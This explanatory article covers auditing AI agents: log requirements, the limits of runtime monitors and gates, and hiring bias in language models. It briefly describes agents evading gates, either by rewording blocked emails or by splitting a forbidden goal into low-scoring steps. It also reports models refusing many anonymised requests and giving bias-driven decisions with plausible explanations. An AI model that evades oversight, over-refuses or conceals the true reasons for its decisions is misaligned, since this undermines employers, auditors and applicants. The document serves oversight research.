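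The outside log recorded whether a program reported success or failure, but not the program's full output, so it could miss a change to the last result of a run, which never goes back to the model. An operator that controls both logs could alter both. If the model supplier keeps its own copies of the model calls, an auditor can check the logs against them. In this test, the supplier's copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log exactly.

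An employer already has some records from outside the assistant, such as the mail server's log. If the assistant's log lists 1,480 rejection emails and the mail server's lists 1,483, three emails need explaining, even if the assistant's log passes every signature check. If recruiters use the same email account as the assistant, the mail server's log may not show whether a recruiter or the assistant sent the extra three. This doubt, which Zhao illustrates with an invented case, is a good reason to give an agent its own account.

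### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict, with ways to measure each.

Action recoverability means that someone can reconstruct the actions that matter. One measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is the average share of necessary fields that the log keeps for them. Suppose the hiring log lists all 2,000 decisions with the applicant and the time, but not the outcome. It covers 100% of the actions and keeps two-thirds of the necessary fields, but the auditor can't tell who got an interview.

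Lifecycle coverage describes how fully a log records the circumstances of an action, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents. If a gate blocked an assistant's first email and the assistant reworded it until it passed, a log of only successful actions would show one ordinary email. The measures are the share of phases the log covers and the total length of the missing phases, since a single missing phase could be one step long or a thousand.

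Policy checkability measures the share of the organisation's rules for which the log contains enough information to tell whether the agent followed them.

To establish who is responsible for an action, an auditor needs a complete chain from the software that acted back to the person who started the task. Aegis records which software made a tool call and which session the call belonged to, but not every earlier handover. If a recruiter's request went through two agents before it reached a database, the first agent might not appear in the log.

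Evidence integrity has four levels: no protection, a log that allows only additions, a hash chain, and signatures. The other conditions depend on it, because an auditor can't rely on fields that someone may have changed. The scale measures only protection against later changes, so Aider's 28 false records, which had a hash chain, would have reached the third level.

The paper gives no guidance on how high the scores should be, and the researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system against all five conditions.

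### When one missing field prevents a verdict

The paper also proves a simple result about rules that a program can check from the fields of a log. Checking each rule requires a certain set of fields. If one of them is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict is "undecidable", however many other events the log contains, because a verdict of "complied" or "violated" requires every field in the set.

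Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to approve each rejection before the assistant emails the applicant. The assistant sends 1,480 rejections, and its log records the recipient, text and time of each email but has no field for approvals. The log would look the same whether a recruiter had approved all of the rejections or none, so the auditor can't use it to clear the employer or to report violations.

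The missing field may exist in another log. In Zhao's invented case, a firm requires a grant from its authorisation server for every outside email with an attachment. One email went to a press address after someone clicked to confirm it in the chat window. The server's log is complete for that period and contains no grant for the email, which proves a violation. The auditor finds no grant for a second email either, but the firm lost the server's log for the hour it was sent while moving its storage, so whether the second email was a violation is undecidable.

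Claims about every action are harder to confirm than to refute. One unapproved rejection email disproves the claim that a recruiter approves every rejection email. To confirm the claim, an auditor has to rule out unlogged emails, and Zhao proves that a log controlled solely by the agent and its operators can't do that. If the agent sent two approved emails and logged both, the log is the same as it would be if the agent had also sent an unapproved third email without logging it. Any method that uses the log to confirm the claim in the first case would also wrongly confirm it in the second. Hash chains and signatures don't help, because the third email was never in the log.

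### How existing agents compare

*Auditable Agents* reports a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. A program called Agent Audit examined their source code without running it and produced 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 (44%) critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it.

The scan is only indirect evidence about logs, as the paper acknowledges, because the program looked for security weaknesses, not missing log fields. The paper argues that a project with unchecked tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project with insecure tools could still keep an excellent log, and one with secure tools could keep none. Some of the findings may also be false alarms, and only 134 were in the highest confidence group. When a later version of the program scanned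 OpenClaw, an AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 findings as probably false.

Dai and colleagues had a language model search the code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model found none, and neither did a second model from another company. People rechecked some of the first model's other findings, but not this one.

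### Working without a log

Sometimes an auditor has the finished text but not the log, perhaps because someone pasted the text into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for recovering which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it chooses. An auditor with all the keys moves a window along the text, scores the words against each key, and marks a change of author where the best match changes. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent.

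In a harder test, three automated procedures had to name the agent responsible for a failure, using transcripts of tasks that several agents had failed together. They were right in 35–54% of cases when the transcripts included the agents' names, but in only 0–4.17% once Nian and colleagues removed the names. The hidden signal raised this to 21.51–24.45%. The procedures still failed to name the right agent in at least three-quarters of cases, so the method is too unreliable to assign blame on its own.

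The signal has to be in place when the agents write the text, and it depends on their cooperation. Nian and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge it. It also cannot replace the other fields of a log. If no system recorded the recruiter's approval, an auditor cannot recover it by analyzing the rejection letter.

### What a deployer's log usually lacks

A deployer can't fill every gap by logging more. Records of training stay with the developer, and so do the activations of a model behind an API. The log also rarely contains the full reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

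Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that no setting returns a model's raw reasoning. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes. On current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty by default. The response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back so the model can continue its work. A customer who asks the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

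OpenAI follows a similar practice. Its *Reasoning models*, in a version that covers GPT-5.5, says that the reasoning is not visible through the API, though customers can request summaries. But a reply in a thread on the company's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing on three models, so an employer that relied on it would have logged blanks. Willison (2026) reports in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Google also returns reasoning in encrypted form.

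An employer that wants summaries in its log therefore has to request them from the start. It can store the encrypted copies too, but an auditor would need the developer's help to read them. By contrast, whoever runs one of OpenAI's open-weight models can log its raw reasoning in full, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can pass that reasoning on.

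Even a log of the full reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision. The summaries in the hiring log might all mention relevant experience but not what caused the gap between groups A and B.

### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log with enough detail for an audit also duplicates sensitive material. The hiring assistant's log could contain CVs, medical notes and the text of every rejection, and a thief could steal them from the log instead of the database. An attacker who finds a complete access token in a log may also be able to use it. The IETF draft recommends recording only an identifier or a hash of the token.

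The employer can reduce the risk by storing metadata and content separately. The main log holds the metadata, such as the actor, tool, time and gate decision, along with a hash of the content. The content itself goes into encrypted storage that fewer people can open. An auditor who later obtains a CV can hash it and confirm that it is the file the agent read. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* takes a similar approach to outside copies, publishing hashes and keeping sensitive records private. A second log creates further copies of personal data, so Zhao advises keeping only the fields the check needs.

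Hashes protect short pieces of data poorly. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. Logging software can prevent this by adding a secret random value before it computes the hash.

Separation also lets an employer delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, software erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the entry and the content's hash. The chain still passes its check because it was built from that hash. The software also adds an entry that records the deletion.

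Deletion limits what an auditor can check. Once the employer has erased the text of an email, the log can still show that a recruiter approved it, but nobody can check whether it contained a medical note. Before setting a deletion date, the employer therefore has to decide which rules it may need to prove it followed. *Auditable Agents* suggests selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but says it has not established which of these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit.

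## Which rules a runtime monitor can enforce

A gate has to decide while the agent is still working, using only the steps so far and the next proposed action, whereas an auditor can wait until the task is over. In 2000, Schneider proved how this limits the rules that a gate, or any other runtime monitor, can enforce. The proof helps explain why a gate can stop the hiring assistant from sending email after it has read a medical note, but can't determine whether a rejected applicant would have got an interview as a member of the other group.

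### Safety properties

Schneider represents a system as the set of all its possible executions. An execution is one whole run, and it may go on forever. He uses the word "policy" broadly, for any condition on the entire set, whether or not a gate could apply it. A property is a policy that each execution meets or breaks on its own. In symbols, a policy P is a property if there is a test p on single executions such that, for any set of executions S:

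P(S) is true exactly when p(σ) is true for every execution σ in S

A rule is a property if it can be checked on one run without knowing about the others. "The assistant never opens the payroll folder" is an example. A monitor works from a single run, so it can enforce only properties.

It also can't rely on future steps. If the run so far already breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the run might end before that step. And the monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it never rejects it at all. A property that fits these restrictions is a safety property, which means that:

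if p(σ) is false, there is a step i such that p is false for every execution that begins with the first i steps of σ

Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. Schneider proved that monitors that follow a program's steps and stop it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. There are also some safety properties that these monitors cannot enforce.

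### A rule with two states

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule is an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as the program takes steps. It starts in the state "no file read", where it allows everything. A file read moves it to the state "file read", where it allows everything except a send. If the program tries to send a message in that state, the monitor stops the program.

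For the hiring assistant, the rule could be "no email to an applicant after reading a medical note":

| State of the gate | Proposed action | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note read | Email an applicant | Allow | No note read |
| No note read | Read a medical note | Allow | Note read |
| Note read | Update interview status | Allow | Note read |
| Note read | Email an applicant | Block | Note read |

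The gate needs to store only whether the assistant has read a medical note during this run. Schneider's monitor ends the run at an attempted violation. A gate could instead report the refusal and let the assistant try something else, but he shows that this would not let the gate enforce any more rules.

Recent monitors for agents use the same idea. *VIGIL* (2026) describes one that turns the written instructions in an agent's "skills" (packaged guides to particular jobs) into rules about the order of tool calls, such as running a certain check before taking an action. *Sapien* (2026) describes an automaton-based monitor in which a language model writes the rules from each user's request, so they can change with the task.

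Access control is also a safety property, because a run violates it at the moment a program attempts an operation it has no permission for. Safety properties are easy to combine. If an action has to pass two monitors, the system obeys both rules, so the employer can add the rule about medical notes without rewriting the permissions.

### Information flow and unlimited waiting

Suppose the employer wants nobody outside the company to learn anything about medical notes from the assistant's emails. This rule is about information flow, and it is not a property.

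To see why, imagine an assistant that ignores the files and decides by tossing a coin. It has four possible runs, because a file with or without a medical note can lead to either an invitation or a rejection. Its emails reveal nothing about the note. A second assistant has only two of those runs, because it rejects everyone with a note and invites everyone without one. Its emails reveal exactly who has a note. A test that judges each run separately has to accept all four runs if it accepts the first assistant, so it also accepts the second.

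*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduces the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on a whole set of executions. Every information-flow rule it examines requires comparing executions. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also classifies requirements about knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

"Every applicant eventually gets an answer" fails for a different reason. It is a property, but no finite record can show a violation, since an applicant who has waited a year might still hear tomorrow. Adding a 14-day deadline turns it into a safety property, because an unanswered application now violates the rule at the end of day 14. A monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the assistant neither delays the deadline nor gets the applicant an answer.

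Schneider noticed this problem with deadlines, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues developed a more exact theory of it in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They separate actions a monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a system failure. A monitor can enforce a safety property only if doing so never requires preventing an action it can only observe.

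They give two similar-looking examples. A monitor can enforce "No login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login. It can't enforce "Deliver within three time units of a request", because the step that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock, which the monitor can't prevent. By the same logic, the employer's gate can impose a two-day wait between a decision and the rejection email, which gives a recruiter time to object. It can't guarantee a reply within 14 days, although it can warn a recruiter on day 12.

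The distinction also matters when people and software share a system. If recruiters can change an applicant's status directly in the database, the assistant's gate might be able to observe the change but not prevent it. The gate's guarantees then cover only what the assistant does.

### Monitors that hold back and insert actions

Besides stopping a program, a monitor can suppress its actions and insert others. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies such monitors, called edit automata. It requires them to be sound, meaning their output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning they preserve the effect of runs that already obey the rule.

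Suppose every rejection in the database must have a written reason, and the assistant records the rejection first and the reason second. The rule is broken between those two steps, so a monitor that can only allow or stop actions would have to block the rejection, even if the reason was about to follow. An edit automaton can hold the rejection back while reporting to the assistant that the change went through. The automaton then writes both to the database when the reason arrives, or leaves the database unchanged if no reason arrives.

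Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique covers a class they call renewal properties, if a program can check the rule on every finite run and a run with no actions obeys it. An endless run obeys a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points where the run so far obeys the property. The class includes all safety properties and some others, but excludes some ordinary requirements. One example is the rule that every file the assistant opens must eventually get a decision, if the assistant always opens the next file before deciding on the previous one. Some file is then always undecided, so a monitor that waits until every open file has a decision would wait forever.

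The technique also depends on the monitor being able to simulate an action without carrying it out. If the assistant emails an applicant to offer interview times and then waits for a reply, the monitor can't simulate the email, because the applicant won't reply to a message that was never sent. If the monitor sends the real email, it can't take it back.

Many of an agent's tool calls are irreversible. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate that must decide on each irreversible call before it happens can enforce only safety properties, even when it can substitute one call for another. Ray's example of a rule that such a gate can't enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate can't retract a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it also disrupts the runs in which a confirmation would have followed.

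Even the most capable edit automaton observes only one run of the program. It gains some freedom over timing, but no information about what the program would have done with a different file.

### What a stricter rule costs

When a monitor can't enforce the rule an organisation wants, it can often enforce a stricter one. Schneider points out that if obeying the stricter rule guarantees obeying the original, a monitor that enforces the stricter rule also enforces the original. However, the stricter rule may forbid acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a gate that prevents leaks by blocking every action also prevents the system from doing any work.

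The rule against email after a medical note is a rough stand-in of this kind. It keeps the assistant from putting the note's contents into an email later in the run, but it also blocks interview invitations that have nothing to do with the note. If the assistant handles 200 applications in one run and reads a medical note in the tenth, it can't email anyone for the rest of the run. Starting a new run for each application would confine the block to the application with the note, if no memory carries over between runs. Even then the rule is imperfect, because an applicant who never gets an expected email might guess why.

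Taint tracking gives a more precise rule. The system labels sensitive or untrusted data and anything derived from it, so the gate can block an email that uses the medical note and allow others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, an agent system that works this way, and reports a modest loss in completed tasks. Taint tracking follows data that the agent passes along, but it doesn't cover everything an outsider could infer from the agent's behaviour.

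The loss can be much larger. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that plans before it acts, and reports results on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. A strict flow rule stopped about 53% of trials, typically because a plan would have passed untrusted data to a more sensitive tool. The share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. Without the rule, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, and the rule prevented those four, so most of the protection in this test came from other parts of the design.

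If a person can approve what the rule would otherwise block, the rule causes interruptions instead of failed tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with flow tracking completed as many tasks as a basic agent without it and needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals. A more precise rule stops less legitimate work, though it may take more effort to build.

Gates also block legitimate work when they can't classify actions accurately. Ray tested a gate that relied on a small language model to judge tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the gate blocked 78% of all calls, and completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive gate blocked only 12% of calls and reduced completed tasks only slightly, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The agent in these tests was weak even without a gate,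 so the exact figures may not apply to better agents.

### Two questions about bias

An employer worried about bias between groups A and B can check the record of what happened to see whether selection rates so far differ by more than 8 points. The employer can't use that record to determine whether a particular applicant would have been selected if only their group membership had differed.

Suppose the assistant rejects applicant 5310, who belongs to group B. The log contains one file and one decision. The employer wants to know what the assistant would have decided on a slightly different file, which the assistant never received. A more detailed log of the run wouldn't show that decision.

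This rule against bias in hiring has the same form as noninterference, a security rule that Clarkson and Schneider discuss. Noninterference requires that the commands of users with secret clearance make no difference to what other users observe. Whether one run is acceptable therefore depends on another run without those commands. Clarkson and Schneider wrote about security and the performance of computer services, so extending their distinction to bias in hiring is an inference from their work.

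Comparing the selection rates of two groups takes only four counts, the number of applicants decided on and the number selected in each group. If 300 of 1,000 applicants have been selected from group A and 220 of 1,000 from group B, the difference is exactly 8 points, which is within the limit. If the assistant then proposes to reject one more applicant from group B, that group's rate would fall to 220 out of 1,001, or 21.98%, and the difference would rise to 8.02 points. The gate can calculate this before the database changes and hold the rejection.

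The employer should write the limit so that it applies only after a minimum number of decisions, and at every point from then on. Without the minimum, the rates could easily be 100% and 0% after one decision in each group. A limit that applied only at the end of the year would have the same problem as the 14-day deadline, because it would be broken by time passing, which the gate can't prevent.

The rule is a safety property only if the gate treats the whole series of decisions as one long execution. If every application is a separate run, the gate needs a record shared across runs. Clarkson and Schneider make a similar distinction for response times. A limit on the average response time within each execution is a property, but a limit on the average over all possible executions is not. The employer can choose to treat a year of hiring as a single execution, but this doesn't help with the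 question about applicant 5310, because a sequence of any length still doesn't contain a decision on the altered file.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) directly supports the part of this argument about rates. Its monitors, which can only issue warnings, take one long sequence of decisions, such as a bank's loans, and estimate the difference between groups after each new event. They estimate the decision-maker's underlying tendency, which is harder than counting past decisions, so each estimate comes with a margin of error.

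A gate that enforces the 8-point limit can't make the decisions fair, either. When the gate holds a rejection, someone still has to give the applicant an answer. An assistant could also stay within the limit while rejecting strong candidates from group B and selecting weaker ones.

### Creating the missing run

To investigate the question about one applicant, the employer can copy the file of applicant 5310, change the details that indicate group membership, such as the name, and give the copy to the assistant in a test where no decision takes effect. The employer can then compare this run with the original.

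Security researchers already use this method. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) mentions secure multi-execution, a technique that generates several runs of a system by supplying different secret inputs. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) present a general framework in which a monitor combines runs it has observed with runs it constructs. They note that some requirements refer to executions the system will never produce. Their examples come from security and from programs that share data, so the application to hiring is again an inference. In a paired test, the employer constructs only the input, and the real assistant must make the decision.

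Without constructed runs, a monitor could search the log for two real applicants whose files match in everything except group, but it would seldom find any because real careers are rarely that similar. The search also takes more memory and computation over time. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor that compares runs has to store those it has already received and check the growing collection again as new ones arrive.

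Changing the name in one of a pair of files changes only one signal of group membership, and a school or sports club may still indicate the original group. The assistant may also give different answers to the same file, so the employer needs to repeat the test before it attributes a different result to the name.

A gate could even copy every live application under a different name and hold any decision that changed with the name. This would at least double the number of model runs. The gate would also no longer be the kind of monitor Schneider analysed, because his proof excludes mechanisms with information about alternative executions. He says such information would make them more powerful.

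### Actions that the monitor misses

The proofs assume that the monitor receives every relevant step and recognises it correctly. A rule against email doesn't block a calendar invitation with the medical note pasted into it, unless the employer has listed calendar invitations as a way of sending messages. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and the rule has to include them all. The gate also has to recognise a medical note. Ray distinguishes rules that ordinary code can check exactly, such as a daily limit on payments, from rules that depend on a fallible judgement about what a text contains. For the second kind, a proof about the gate doesn't protect against a wrong label.

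For some very expressive rule languages, no program can decide in every case whether a monitor could enforce a given rule.

An agent that writes code may also be able to bypass the gate. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat the gate's coverage as an assumption about the agent's environment. They also assume that agents don't plan around the gate. An agent with a long memory and access to its own policy scores could, in principle, learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

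Even when the gate intercepts code, it may treat a whole script as one step. Suppose the hiring assistant writes a script that reads 50 applications and posts their contents to a website. The gate receives a single proposed action, "run script", instead of the 50 reads followed by a send that the automaton needs as input. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a sandbox that presents each of the script's system calls to the gate as a separate step, but they consider connecting the sandbox to the gate an unsolved engineering problem. For high-risk uses, they recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox.

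## Why bias from training data passes through a gate

A gate that intercepts every step and classifies it correctly can still leave the hiring assistant's gap between 30% and 22% unchanged. The gap comes from the model's weights, and the gate receives only a series of ordinary proposals to invite or reject an applicant.

### How bias gets into the weights

Skewed samples are one way bias enters a model. Suppose 90 of every 100 senior engineers in the training text belong to group A. A model trained to predict this text learns to associate senior engineering with group A, even though the text contains no claim that group B is less able. The model also has fewer examples from which to learn what group B's schools and certificates are worth.

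A model can also learn bias more directly, from past decisions. A developer may train a hiring tool on old applications, each labelled with whether the company hired the person. If recruiters turned down good applicants from group B, training adjusts the weights to reproduce those mistakes. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, describe the best-known case, from 2018, in which an Amazon tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

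In that case "women's" was a proxy, a feature that carries information about a person's group without naming it. A college, a postcode or a hobby can do the same, so deleting the group label from the training data often leaves the bias in place.

Bias can also enter a model through human ratings. Developers commonly pay people to compare a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then use its scores to further adjust the first model's weights. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that outsiders know little about who rates the answers in most datasets of such ratings. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

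The model turns the text of an application into activations and then into probabilities for the next words of its response. Suppose it gives "interview" a probability of 52% for one file and 48% for the same file with a different sports club. If the assistant takes the likelier answer, changing the club changes the outcome. Very strong and very weak applicants would get the same answer either way, so a small shift mostly affects borderline cases.

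### A biased pattern made of permitted actions

The assistant rejected 1,480 applicants, 700 from group A and 780 from group B. It has permission to change an applicant's status, so the access rule returns 0 for each of the 780 rejections in group B. A recruiter approved each one, and the assistant read no medical notes. The emails thank the applicants and wish them well, so a text filter doesn't flag them. Each log entry has every field an auditor would need, and its hash matches the chain.

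The other 779 rejections pass in the same way. If the assistant had invited group B at group A's rate, 80 more people in group B would have got an interview, but nothing in the emails or the log shows which 80. The recruiter who approves the rejections can't tell either, because most files contain some plausible reason to say no. Only adding up many decisions can reveal the gap.

### Bias that the deployer adds

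Some gaps have causes outside training. The employer writes the prompt, chooses the documents the assistant retrieves and sets the rule that turns scores into invitations. Suppose the employer gives the assistant profiles of ten successful employees as a guide, and nine of them are in group A. The assistant may then favour applicants who resemble group A, even if the model would have treated both groups alike without the profiles. A gate can block the profiles because they enter the model as text.

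The order in which a model sees applicants also affects its choices. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models on 210 artificial CVs. When the models compared two CVs, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested other models and found a small advantage for the first of four candidates, so an employer can't assume that a particular position helps. If one group tends to apply earlier and the employer lists applications by date, the order alone could create a gap between groups.

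The form of the question can also change the outcome. In one test by Roy and colleagues, removing three required qualifications cut a CV's average score from 72 to 59.5. When the same model could answer only "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted both versions every time.

| Cause of the gap | Who controls it | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, labels and ratings | Developer | Remove some cues from the input, but not change the weights |
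| Wording of the prompt | Deployer | Allow only approved wording |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer | Block or edit them |
| Order of applicants | Deployer | Shuffle them, or run each comparison in both orders |
| Selection rule | Deployer | Apply a tested cut-off in ordinary code |

To separate the causes, the employer can change one thing at a time. If removing the ten profiles eliminates the gap, the profiles helped cause it. If the gap persists across several prompts and orders but disappears with another model, training is the more likely cause. The two causes can also combine, since a prompt that seems neutral can bring out a bias the model had not shown before.

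### Realistic prompts and failed instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found this effect in every model they tested. They tested three commercial model families (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). They took 111 real CVs from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or White candidate and a man or a woman. The model then decided whether to interview the candidate. Because the rest of the CV stayed the same, any difference in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns or from chance.

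Every prompt also included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. In a simple setting, the instructions seemed to work. The open-weight models showed gaps of less than about 2 percentage points.

The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include. Adding Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page raised the gap in Mistral's interview rates from 2 points to 11. The commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps averaged about 12 points across the four instructions and reached 15 with particular instructions.

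All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. They didn't include detailed job descriptions, and they tested only two racial groups and two genders. The models are also well behind today's, so the figures are better evidence that simple tests can miss a bias than of how large the bias is now.

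Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks then looked at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government and military experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

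### A correction inside the activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the open-weight models' activations while the models ran. They first gave each model a separate set of artificial texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction along which the model's activations differ with race or gender. They rescaled this direction to a standard length to get u, then found b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.

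When the model reads a CV, the correction moves each activation vector v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose the group averages are 4 and 2, so b is 3. One name produces a reading of 3.8 and another 2.1, and the correction sets both to 3. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model keeps most of its information about the candidate's experience. The correction does this for race and gender, at every word and in every layer of the model.

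The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. Models had also responded to a less obvious cue, favouring candidates who belonged to the alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black colleges, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. The correction removed most of that gap too, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from other texts.

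The correction's side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3. In the realistic setting, the smaller Gemma-3 also accepted 67.0% of candidates, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. But raising one group's acceptance rate by 12 points to match another group of equal size raises the overall rate by only 6 points, so the correction probably also made the model more lenient.

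This is a runtime control because it changes no weights. But it works inside the model, so only whoever runs the model can apply it.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A paired test finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for biases in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. Another writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. A check then discards pairs that differ in other ways, and this step eliminated 42% of the proposed factors.

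The target model then judges both versions and explains its decisions. The program looks at the pairs where the decision changed. If the changes went both ways equally often, the factor probably had no systematic effect. The program reports a factor if the imbalance passes a strict statistical test and no more than 30% of the explanations for those pairs cite the factor as a reason. It starts with a small sample and drops unpromising factors early, which saves about a third of the computation.

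Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or other cues that suggested they were Black. One model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, a factor that nobody had specified beforehand. Effects across the three tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

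An effect of 5 percentage points means the model accepts 50 more of every 1,000 applications with one version of the factor than with the other. That could matter a lot to a large employer, but few recruiters would notice it while reading files. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any such systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. For example, speaking Spanish may be a good reason to interview someone for a job with Spanish-speaking customers. The estimates are imprecise, and about a third of the reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero.

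In a separate check, the method found 85% of the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues had planted in a model. But a clean result doesn't always mean the model is unbiased. Grok had few reported biases largely because it mentions demographic details so often that the program filtered those details out. Effects the model doesn't cite are harder for an employer to find, because they don't appear in a log of its reasoning.

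### Gates that remove names

A gate can remove an applicant's name before the model receives the CV. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 Japanese-format CVs and five models. Women's names raised the score by about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender did not significantly reduce this effect, but a filter that removed the names eliminated nearly all of it.

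The filter made the two versions identical by replacing the name, their only difference, with a placeholder. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests containing the placeholder, so an employer should test a filter together with the model behind it.

Real CVs contain other cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. They kept the qualifications the same but varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version listed Tamil and temple volunteering, while another listed Mandarin and a robotics club.

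When Tan and colleagues asked models to guess a candidate's group, the models scored at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender, where 1 is perfect. They could infer ethnicity from the candidate's languages alone, and they inferred gender from the combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies.

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models judge the CVs. Versions that suggested Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked highest, and those that suggested Malay and Indian candidates ranked lowest. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points, whether a model compared each version with a plain CV or scored every CV separately. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the gap, and on average slightly increased it.

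Shortlisting only the CVs with the highest score for a job made small differences matter more, because a single point could exclude someone. All the CV versions for a job were equally qualified and should have tied for first place, but on average, a group had a CV with the top score in only about 30% of the jobs.

Tan and colleagues chose strongly stereotyped cues, and they warn that the results don't estimate real rates of discrimination. Some cues might also suggest useful skills, as a robotics club could for an engineer. But when the versions differed only in stated languages and the job had no language requirement, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested.

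An employer could therefore have its gate remove languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies as well as names. In this experiment, that would have made all the versions of each CV identical. But a real CV would still list schools and former employers, and an employer that needs an interpreter can't delete languages. Each removal also leaves the assistant with less information for choosing good candidates.

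Anzenberg and colleagues tested models on about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. They divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. General-purpose models scored between 0.64 and 0.81. The invented hiring assistant would score 0.73 (22 divided by 30). All four researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own hiring model scored 0.957 in the same comparison. Real applicants differ in qualifications, so the ratios don't measure how much of the difference came from bias.

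### Studies that found little or no bias

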